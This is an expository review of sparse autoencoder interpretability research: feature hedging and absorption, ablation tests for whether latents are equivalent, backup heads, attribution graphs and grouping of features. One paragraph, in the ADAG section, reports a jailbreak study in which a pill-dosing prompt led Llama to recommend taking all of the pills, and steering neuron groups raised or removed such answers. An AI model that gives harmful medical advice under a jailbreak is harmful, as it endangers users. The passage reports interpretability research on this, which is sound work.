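Hedging also occurs in real SAEs. When the researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents and continued training, the new latent learned to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost most of this direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links, so it had apparently included part of the stylesheet concept. Hedging was much worse in narrow SAEs, but it occurred in every SAE tested, including the largest, which had 65,536 latents.

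Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when it is cheaper to replace specific latents entirely with a general one. They also call this absorption, but here the general latent replaces the specific ones. Suppose that "apple" and "banana" share a "fruit" direction of length 1, and each adds a separate part of length $\alpha$. If $k$ fruits are present and each active latent costs $\lambda$, separate latents cost $k\lambda$. A single "fruit" latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is at least as cheap when

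$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With two fruits and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. The formula predicted the change to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings. The evidence from a real model, Pythia 160M, is less direct. The SAEs' decoder directions for families of related words followed the predicted order, but this does not show that training crossed the threshold.

Matryoshka SAEs are prone to hedging because their inner groups act as narrow SAEs. But hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel. *Feature Hedging* therefore gives the inner groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 recovered all four almost perfectly. On Gemma 2 2B, setting each group's weight to about 0.75 times that of the next larger group outperformed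 both standard Matryoshka SAEs and ordinary SAEs on several tests, including feature splitting and sparse probing. Some hedging and absorption remained, and the paper suggests that different latents may need different weights.

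## Do the two change the output in the same way?

A causal criterion counts two features as the same if removing either one changes the network's output in the same way. Firing patterns and decoder directions describe a latent but don't show its effect on the output. If ablating either of two coffee latents makes the same words less likely, by similar amounts and in the same texts, treating them as one takes little away from an explanation of the model's answers.

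### Comparing two ablations

To apply this criterion, we have to decide how similar the two changes must be. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, uses a measure called the output error. Let $\delta_1$ be the change in the network's output when a researcher ablates the first latent, and $\delta_2$ the change when they ablate the second one instead. The output error is

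$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta_2 - \delta_1 \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_1 \rVert^2}$$

where the sums run over a set of inputs. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

If the second ablation changes the output in the same direction as the first but only half as much, the error is 0.25 and the pair just passes. If the second ablation doesn't change the output, the error is 1. If the two changes are equally large but perpendicular, the error is 2.

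The error depends on the order of the two latents. It is 0.25 when the second latent's change is half the first's, but swapping the latents raises it to 1. Testing in one direction suits Li's purpose, which was to check whether an edit made with one SAE could be repeated with another, but someone deciding whether to merge two latents should run the test in both directions.

### A cheaper test at the edited layer

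The output test is slow because the rest of the network has to run again for every ablation. Li therefore also compared what the two latents add at the layer where the ablation takes place. Each latent adds its activation times a direction of length 1. If we put these contributions in place of the output changes and expand the square, we get the layer error:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

- $c$ is the decoder cosine. It is 1 if the latents add the same direction.
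- $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations, treated as lists with one entry per token. It is 1 if they fire on the same tokens in the same proportions, and 0 if they never fire together.
- $r$ is the size of the second latent's list of activations divided by the size of the first's. It is 1 if the latents are equally active overall.

The 1 and the $r^2$ are the squared sizes of the two contributions, relative to the first, and the last term subtracts their overlap. With $r$ = 1, $c$ = 0.96 and $\rho$ = 0.95, the error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.18. Here is that pair beside two others, all with $r$ = 1:

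| Decoder cosine $c$ | Activation cosine $\rho$ | Layer error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.18 | Passes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.38 | Fails |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Fails |

The two features in the middle pair look similar on each measure alone, but their shortfalls compound when the measures are multiplied. The features in the last pair add exactly the same direction, but too often at different times. When $r$ is 1, a pair passes only if the product of $c$ and $\rho$ is at least 0.875, and no value of $r$ lets a pair pass if that product is below about 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7, Zhang and Wang's cut-off for redundancy, could therefore never pass.

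Two latents that never fire together have a layer error above 1, however similar their directions, because each is ablated only where it fires. The latents for capital and lower-case L would fail this ablation test, and so would a general latent and a specific one that fires in its place on some inputs. Steering, which Zhang and Wang used on the latents for "the" and "whose", shows what two latents would do in the same context rather than what they actually do in their own, so a pair can pass one test and fail the other.

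### How often matched latents pass

Li studied two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which cut an image into patches and compute a list of activations for each patch. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs on the same activations from different random seeds and sampled 128 latents from each SAE. Li paired each sampled latent with a partner in each of the other four SAEs, using a one-to-one matching by decoder cosine like Paulo and Belrose's. Li then tested the resulting 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting on 500 images not used for training.

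Li also tried to predict the results without running the later layers. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the cosine between the encoder rows is at least 0.71. The layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25.

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Errors of the cosine rule | Errors of the layer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 304 (12%) | 57 | 34 |
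| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 1,057 (41%) | 66 | 23 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 1,790 (70%) | 86 | 34 |

The cosine rule was wrong on at most 3.4% of pairs and the layer rule on at most 1.3%. These rates look less impressive for DINOv2's layer 6, where always predicting failure would be wrong on only 12% of pairs. The cosine rule missed 53 of the 304 pairs that passed there. Li added the layer rule after seeing the main results, but it also made fewer errors than the cosine rule on 500 new images, with 27 to 42 per setting compared with 56 to 81.

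Unrelated latents almost never passed. When Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. When the SAEs were trained on random numbers with the same covariance as the real activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed. When Li shuffled the partners among the trained latents, none of the 4,608 pairs passed. Matching decoder directions were not enough for a pair to pass. Li made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder direction but assigned the encoders to different latents, so that each pair had a decoder cosine of 1, and none of these 640 pairs passed.

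A latent might fail because the second SAE has split it into several. To allow for this, Li replaced the single partner with a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE. Among pairs with an encoder or decoder cosine of 0.7 or less, at most 11 per setting then passed, so splitting doesn't explain most of the failures.

The layer rule takes about a hundredth of a second per pair at DINOv2's layer 6, while the output test takes about a second. But agreement at one layer does not guarantee agreement at the output. One pair from DINOv2's layer 11 had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, on images that Li had not used for anything else. Only one more layer and a final rescaling step separate the two measurements. The error was already 0.408 before the rescaling, so most of the increase came from that layer.

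Li compared SAEs trained from different seeds, so applying the test to two latents of the same SAE is an extension. The formulas still work because they use only each latent's contribution. But latents from two SAEs are alternative descriptions of the same activation, whereas two latents of one SAE both contribute to its reconstruction. Suppose two latents in one SAE always fire together and each adds 2 in the same direction. Removing either one takes away 2, so the pair passes with an error of zero. But the other latent still adds 2, so a researcher would have to ablate both to remove the concept.

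### Matches that never fire

Researchers often decide that a latent stands for a concept because its decoder direction is close to a known direction for that concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this inference on a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. Because the correct direction for each feature was known, Bal could find the latent closest to it, present the feature alone and ablate that latent.

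In a poorly trained SAE that kept only the 13 largest latent activations, 17 of the 22 closest latents never fired when their feature was present. One of these had a cosine of 0.92 with its feature, above the usual cut-off of 0.90, so the feature counted as recovered by the geometric measure. But ablating the latent did nothing, because its activation was already zero. According to Bal, the latent was never among the 13 because other latents always had larger activations.

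A well-trained SAE that kept four latents had a different problem. Two of its latents never fired for features they matched with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, ignoring sign. The toy network, like the one Elhage and colleagues trained, had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so each one fired for only one feature of its pair. A signed cosine would have revealed the mismatch.

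These latents could still steer the output. When Bal pushed one of them in the negative direction, the output for the feature it had missed rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. Removing a latent and adding its direction can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether it carries a concept.

The evidence from a real language model is limited. Bal checked 83 concepts in an SAE for GPT-2 Small, estimating each concept's direction from example sentences. Only seven concepts had a latent whose cosine with the estimated direction was at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired for its concept.

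Silent latents are also a problem for the causal criterion, because any two latents that never fire on the test inputs have no effect and so count as the same, even if they represent different concepts. Li avoided this by testing only latents that fired on at least eight images in each test set and had an effect above a small minimum.

### Does one latent have one effect?

The criterion is easiest to apply if each latent does the same thing wherever it fires. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found that this is rare. They took three SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B and removed each latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active. Each time, they recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. To see whether a latent's $n$ effects pointed the same way, they averaged the cosine over all pairs of contexts:

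$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in context $i$. A value near 1 means that removing the latent always pushes the scores in the same direction. Low values can arise in several ways, so they also checked whether the effects lay along one line but pointed in both directions, formed a few clusters, or stayed within a few dimensions.

The researchers expected the consistency of a latent's effect to depend on its role. A latent tied to a fixed fact, such as which country a city is in, might always affect the same words. A latent that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Of 10,632 latents associated with cities and countries that had enough data, only 25 had a single consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler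 structure, usually spread over several dimensions. Of 239 latents selected for copying, labelling, rule-following and translation tasks, three had a single consistent direction.

The second group still affected the model's performance. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine latents together from one SAE, accuracy on the labelling task fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine randomly chosen latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. However, many latents in both groups fitted none of the categories, and the study covers one layer of one small model.

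If effects vary this much, comparing two latents by their average effects can be misleading. Suppose removing latent 1 lowers the score for "apple" by 1 in one prompt and the score for "car" by 1 in another, while removing latent 2 lowers "car" by 1 in the first prompt and "apple" by 1 in the second. Each lowers both scores by 0.5 on average, so their average effects are identical. But the squared difference between their effects is 2 in each prompt, so the output error is (2 + 2)/(1 + 1) = 2. Li's test would detect this difference because it compares the two effects on each input before adding up the results.

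### Backups and joint ablation

Removing units one at a time can also hide what they do. Suppose a later unit fires if at least one of two latents fires. When both fire, removing only one leaves the later unit on, but removing both turns it off. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this an OR gate. They contrast it with an AND gate, which needs both inputs, and an ADDER gate, which sums them.

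We can distinguish these cases by removing the two units together. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the effects of removing each one and $E_{AB}$ is the effect of removing both, their interaction is

$$I = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B$$

In the table, the effect is the fall in the later unit's activation, and each input to the ADDER contributes 1.

| Gate | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
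| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues found that OR gates in language models typically join backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often join different functions that are both necessary. Ablating one input at a time can therefore mislead in both cases, because each input to an OR gate seems to do nothing and the two inputs to an AND gate seem to do the same thing. For example, a unit that promotes "Paris" might need both a "France" latent and a "capital city" latent. Removing either would lower the score for "Paris" equally, although they stand for different concepts. Tests on other prompts could separate them, since only the "France" latent should matter for a question about French cheese.

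Chen and colleagues also did the reverse, starting from a run on an altered input and restoring one unit at a time. Restoring one input is enough to turn on an OR gate but not an AND gate, so removing units in some runs and restoring them in others can identify both kinds of gate.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured a large interaction between attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". On average over many such prompts, its score for the correct name was 2.57 higher than for the wrong one. Earlier research had identified three main heads that supply the name and eight backups.

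Removing the three main heads reduced the lead by only 0.28, and removing the eight backups reduced it by 0.30. Removing all eleven reduced it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is therefore

$$1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$$

which is more than half of the joint effect. Adding up the effects of removing the eleven heads one at a time gives only 0.67. The backups made up for the missing heads: when the main heads were gone, the backups' direct contribution to the lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

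Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit if we measure only its activation, its local influence on the output and the effect of removing it alone. They therefore removed the main heads first and ranked the remaining heads by how much their effects grew. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

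A positive interaction doesn't prove that two units stand for one concept. Smoke and heat interact positively in an alarm that sounds for either one, but they are different things. Duplicates also don't always interact. In the earlier example of duplicate neurons with outgoing weights of 3 and −1, the interaction is 10 − 15 + 5 = 0. The effect of removing both equals the sum of the separate effects because the next neuron adds its inputs.

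The word "redundancy" can describe two components whose combined removal has either less or more effect than the sum of their separate removals. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes tests on 20 pairs of SAE latents in a network trained on data from individual cells. Removing two latents from the same biological pathway together typically had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and no pair exceeded the sum. The paper calls this redundancy because the effects overlap. Backup heads are also called redundant, but removing them together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

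Strong interactions may be uncommon among the latents that are active on a given prompt. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed random subsets of the 16 most active latents at one layer and tried to predict the model's behaviour by adding up the latents' individual effects. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the sum left about 2% of the variation unexplained on the median prompt. By the same measure, a two-input OR or AND gate would leave a third unexplained.

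Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the sums of single-ablation effects ranked unseen subsets of latents almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for each pair of latents raised this to 0.996. Pairs mattered more when Ma and colleagues combined several steering directions on a set of exam questions, where adding pair terms raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. Single ablations are therefore often a good guide to the joint effect of a group of active latents. But the ablation experiment covered only latents within a single layer, so it does not show whether latents in different layers can replace each other.

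### Choosing what to measure

Even a joint ablation can mislead if the outcome measure is too coarse. Suppose removing one latent makes the model answer "John" instead of "Mary", and removing another makes it answer "the". Both answers are wrong, so the two removals have the same effect on accuracy, even though the first changes which name the model gives and the second stops it from giving a name.

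Gong and colleagues found that accuracy can be misleading when they compared different ways of choosing eight backup heads. Removing the main heads and the known backups left the model with 71% accuracy, while removing the main heads and eight heads chosen by another method left it with 18%. Of all the choices they tested, the one that left 18% changed the model's lead for the correct name in the way least like removing the known backups, even though the larger loss of accuracy made it look like a more successful search for backups.

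More detailed measures can still miss differences if researchers test only one kind of text. On sentences about Mary and John, removing either of two other sets of eight heads came about equally close to reproducing the effect of removing the known backups, both on the lead for the correct name and on the probabilities of all possible next words. But on unrelated text, removing one set changed the model's predictions about three times as much as removing the other.

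A less detailed measure doesn't always change the result. Li's main test used the output for every patch of an image, but many programs use only one summary of the whole image. When Li repeated the test on that summary, between 13% and 69% of pairs passed, almost the same range as before.

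## Do later parts of the network use them in the same way?

Two features can have the same effect on the output even though later layers use them differently. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found an example in how a small language model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Features for the word "sport" feed features that promote sports in general, including football. Features for Michael Jordan feed features about basketball, which promote "basketball" and work against "football". Ablating either group made "basketball" much less likely but had less effect on the other group, so the two groups contribute along separate routes. Someone who measured only the score for "basketball" after each ablation could count them as one concept.

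Later layers can also use two features in the same way when the features represent different things. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, one feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and another responds to 7 plus 8. Both feed features that promote answers ending in 5, so the two are interchangeable if we look only at that connection. A test of how later layers use features therefore also has to consider which inputs activate each feature.

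### Tracing one feature's influence on another

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on a given prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the network's neurons with the features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of copying its activations. They also froze the network's attention, which controls how much each position copies from earlier tokens, at its values for that prompt. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and the transcoder's errors. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph, with the weight

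$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how strongly the earlier feature $s$ fires, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of its activity adds to the input of the later feature $t$. In the simplest case, $w_{s \to t}$ is the dot product of the direction that $s$ adds and the encoder row of $t$.

Suppose two features both have an activation of 2. One has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the other has (0.6, 0, 0.8), so their decoder cosine is only 0.36. A later feature with the encoder row (1, 0, 0) still receives the same input from each, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A later feature with the row (0, 1, 0) receives 1.6 from the first and nothing from the second. If only the later feature with the row (1, 0, 0) matters on a prompt, the two earlier features have the same use there.

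A graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the parts that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the amount of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. On 20 prompts, they also compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the change in the second feature when they ablated the first. The rank correlation was 0.72.

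### Grouping by hand

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers combine features into supernodes. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. All three have positive arrows to the same later nodes, and only the word's first letter matters on this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one.

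Researchers who group features into supernodes generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. Beyond that, the grouping depends on what they are trying to explain. The supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on his name, because only its response to his name matters for the prompt being studied. The researchers tried clustering features automatically by decoder direction and by the arrows in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

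They acknowledge that grouping by hand is slow and probably loses information. It also makes prompts hard to compare. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a supernode labelled "say 'during'" would have different members on different prompts.

Even a sensible merge can hide part of the mechanism. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer had a long path made up only of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can add to the outputs of all later layers, reduced this path to features in layer 1. The simpler graph is easier to read, but it omits an interaction visible in the longer one, where Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer.

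### Comparing what drives a feature with what it drives

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They give each neuron two profiles on every prompt. The input profile records how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile records how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each leading candidate for the next token. They compare two neurons' input profiles by cosine, do the same for their output profiles, and replace negative results with zero. If the two results are $u$ and $v$, the neurons' similarity on that prompt is their harmonic mean:

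$$S = \frac{2uv}{u + v}$$

If either result is zero, so is the similarity. The table compares this with an ordinary mean for three invented pairs.

| Input cosine | Output cosine | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last two neurons respond to much the same words but push the output in opposite directions. Their similarity is still slightly positive under an ordinary mean but zero under the harmonic mean. This matters for steering because if one neuron in a group adds 3 to the score for "Austin" and another subtracts 3, doubling both leaves the score unchanged, and a researcher might conclude that the group has nothing to do with Austin.

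Arora and colleagues tested the method on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They divided the neurons into 64 groups and counted the pairs within a group that had opposite effects on every output. The harmonic mean left 0.0% of such pairs, compared with 0.5% for an ordinary mean with negative values set to zero. Three standard clustering methods, applied to the two profiles joined end to end, left between 10% and 23%. Most of the improvement over these standard methods therefore didn't depend on the harmonic mean.

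Two neurons with a similarity of zero can also end up in the same group, because both may resemble a third. When the researchers skipped a normalisation step in the clustering, the harmonic mean left 11.7% of pairs opposed. The final groups weren't sharply separated either. They scored 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 that compares similarity within groups to similarity between them.

Ablating the groups gave mostly sensible results. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Without a group labelled "Dallas Texas", that fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Without a group that promotes the first word of capital cities' names, its answer changed to "Texas".

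The researchers also studied a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer it should refuse. In the prompt, a hurried user complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks which of five leftover pills to take. Llama sometimes recommends taking all of them, and 28% of its answers in the test were harmful. Ablating a group of 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised the harmful share to 88%, but also raised the incoherent share from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activity of a group that responds to "ridiculous" raised the harmful share from 28% to 90%. Ablating a group labelled "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, although the label suggests that this would increase them.

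ADAG groups neurons by the words they respond to and their effects on the final scores. Its output profile adds up a neuron's effects on those scores, regardless of which later neurons carry them. The method will therefore treat two neurons as alike if they respond to the same words and promote the same answers, even through different intermediate steps. Attribution graphs contain those steps, but ADAG doesn't use them to form its groups.

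### A feature for X and a feature that says X

A common mistake is to merge a feature for a concept with one that makes the model mention it. A "Texas" feature might fire on the word "Texas", while a "say Texas" feature fires just before it, on words such as "is" or "the", and makes "Texas" more likely to come next. Both may appear in a list of Texas features because the texts that activate them all contain the word. Features for harmful requests and features for refusing them may be a similar pair.

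Ameisen and colleagues made a related mistake with arithmetic. They first thought the feature for 6 plus 9 was for sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the texts where it fired. They corrected this by plotting its activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, separate these roles by testing features on several related prompts. They start with an attribution graph for Gemma 2 2B, have a language model write four or five variations on the original prompt, and record the word on which each feature fires most strongly. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature peaked on "is". In the variations it also peaked on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so they labelled it "Say (capital)".

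Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles:

- a detector for a single word
- a detector for a small family of related words
- a relationship feature, which fires diffusely across the prompt
- a "say X" feature

Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. For the Dallas prompt, this rule put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, including separate ones for "Texas" and "Say (Texas)".

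To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answers. For example, they suppressed the features for Indiana and its capital and amplified those for Minnesota, to see whether the model would answer "Saint Paul" instead of "Indianapolis". As a control, they repeated each swap with random features from outside the groups, matching the number of features in each layer. For every pair, they tried several combinations of groups and steering strengths and counted a success if any combination worked. They ran the same search with the random sets.

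| Task | Pairs tested | Labelled groups | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Capital swaps succeeded only 4.2% of the time when they used the most influential features in the graph, chosen without regard to their labels. This suggests that the content of the groups matters, not just their size or importance. In three of the four tasks, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did but rarely produced the intended new one, so the random sets would have scored higher on a test that measured only suppression.

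For the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo compared the automatic groups with groups made by people. They tried to change the answers for the other 49 states to "Austin", and succeeded 40 times with the automatic groups and 38 times with the human ones. The human groups contained only 21 features, so most of the 458 features seem to have made little difference to this test. Birardi and Paulo didn't compare their method with other automatic groupings, so the swaps don't show that these particular divisions were necessary, and a coarser grouping might have worked as well.

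### Grouping from written descriptions

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model, GPT-5 mini, group the features. It described each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest and revised the result. They instructed it to keep features for X, features that say X and features that suppress X in separate groups. It could also adjust the level of detail to the prompt, for instance by merging features for neighbouring southern states but keeping Texas separate on the Dallas question.

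Patel and colleagues compared these automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. They gave a language model a description of a group and asked it to pick which of ten features belonged to that group. The model was right 66.6% of the time for human-made groups, 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size, and 22.1% for random groups. Human-made and automatic groups scored about equally when the model had to identify texts that activate a group's members.

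They also tested the method on 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as getting from Dallas to Texas before naming Austin. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing that group generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activity made the answer more likely.

The results on arithmetic were much less useful. Of 1,885 groups from about 200 addition problems, only 12 had names that described a step in the calculation. Most names referred to digits or symbols in the prompt. Even so, the language model picked the right member of a group 87% of the time on a sample of these graphs. Features about digits can form a coherent group even if some help estimate the size of the answer and others help find its last digit.

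This is less surprising given that the annotator receives the features' descriptions but not their layers, their positions, or the arrows between them. It therefore groups features by what they seem to be about, and the steering test checks only whether a group as a whole affects the answer.

### Training SAEs on what happens downstream

All these methods group features after training. Another approach is to train an SAE so that it has less reason to learn distinctions that later layers ignore. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-2 Small with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the network and compared the outputs. Their "end-to-end" loss is

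$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where KL measures how far the new next-token probabilities $\hat{y}$ are from the original ones $y$. The loss doesn't require the SAE to copy the activations themselves. If a standard SAE splits a latent because two groups of activations look slightly different, but the network then treats them identically, the split earns nothing under this loss.

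The reconstruction may produce the right output even if later layers compute it differently. Braun and colleagues therefore trained another version of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) with an extra penalty for changing the activations in those layers. They compared three SAEs that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| What the SAE has to match | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction error |
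|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

To look for splitting, they measured the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour's. The average for the standard SAE was 0.166 higher than for the output-only version and 0.04 higher than for the version that also matched later activations. The difference remained when they accounted for the number of latents in use. This suggests that end-to-end SAEs split features less, though similar directions are only a rough sign of splitting.

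The larger reduction also came from the less trustworthy SAE. The output-only version produced activations in later layers that were much further from the original ones, so the network was probably computing its answer differently. This SAE's latents also varied with the random seed. The version that stayed closer to the network's usual computation had only slightly more distinct directions than the standard SAE, although it needed far fewer latents. The smaller difference is probably the better guide to how much of the splitting makes no difference to later layers.

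Later work has kept the idea but changed the training. In its comparison of SAE types, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the output-only loss with a fixed number of active latents. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trains an SAE in the usual way and then briefly fine-tunes it to match both the activations and the output. This slightly outperformed full end-to-end training, which takes much longer.

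### Same use on one prompt, different use on another

The three "Digital" features served the same purpose because the model was writing an acronym. If it had to copy the word exactly, the difference between "digital" and "DIGITAL" would matter, and merging the features could hide the cause of an error.

In Arora and colleagues' results, one group's effect changes within a single task. The group, labelled "state name bias", promotes the names of states. On the question whose answer is Sacramento, ablating this group lowered the probability of "Sacramento" to 74%, while ablating most other groups left it at 93% or more. On the question whose answer is Atlanta, the model tended to say "Georgia" instead, and ablating the same group raised the probability of "Atlanta" to 44%, higher than ablating any other group did. A researcher who saw only one of these questions could conclude that the group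 helps the model name capitals or that it interferes, depending on the question.

ADAG adds to this problem by averaging the similarity of two neurons only over prompts where both appear in the graph. A pair that appears together once in 100 prompts, with a similarity of 0.9, scores higher than a pair that appears together in all 100 with a similarity of 0.8. If two neurons never appear together, their similarity is zero, even if both promote "during" in different contexts.

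Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't show how features affect where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed the model copying the letter B from the right option, but not how it had chosen that option. Interventions showed that three "correct answer" features were crucial, probably because they directed attention to that option. Two features with the same arrows in a graph could therefore still direct attention to different places.

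It might seem better to compare connections that don't depend on the prompt. For a transcoder, the fixed weight $V_{ij}$ between features $i$ and $j$ can be calculated from the direction that $i$ adds and the encoder row of $j$. But millions of features share the same space, so many pairs have large weights by accident and never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying each weight by a measure of co-activation:

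$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large collection of text. If two features never fire together, the result is zero, however large $V_{ij}$ is. This weighting made the connections of a "say a game name" feature much easier to interpret, but it also ranked some very small weights highly because their features often fired together. It also misses inhibition, because a feature that always silences another is never active alongside it.

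## Can several features be parts of one concept?

Two related latents may be different parts of one concept, rather than copies of each other or separate concepts. They would then be like the hour hand and minute hand of a clock, which together show the time. Merging the parts would lose information, but neither part alone represents the whole concept.

The best-known example is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B place the days in order around a circle, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. A latent that fires only on Tuesday marks one point on this circle. Replacing the seven latents for individual days with one "day of the week" latent would make the days indistinguishable, while listing the seven as unrelated would leave out their order.

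### Why an SAE divides a circle

Four latents pointing right, left, up and down could rebuild every point on the circle. But Tuesday would then need the "right" latent at 0.62 and the "up" latent at 0.78, a total activity of 1.40. A latent that points straight at Tuesday needs an activity of only 1, so the sparsity penalty favours many latents around the circle.

Neighbouring latents on a circle have similar directions, so Engels and colleagues searched for such structures by grouping an SAE's latents according to the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the shape of the resulting points. In GPT-2 Small, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century.

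They also proposed a test for whether a structure with several dimensions breaks into simpler parts. It does if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they divide into two parts that meet one of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be.
- The parts are never active together, as with separate directions for different breeds of dog.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is

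$$S = \min I(a; b)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the parts $a$ and $b$, meaning how much one part reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. It is zero if some rotation makes the parts independent. For seven equally common days placed exactly on a circle, it is 1.95 bits, because the horizontal position always leaves at most two possible vertical positions.

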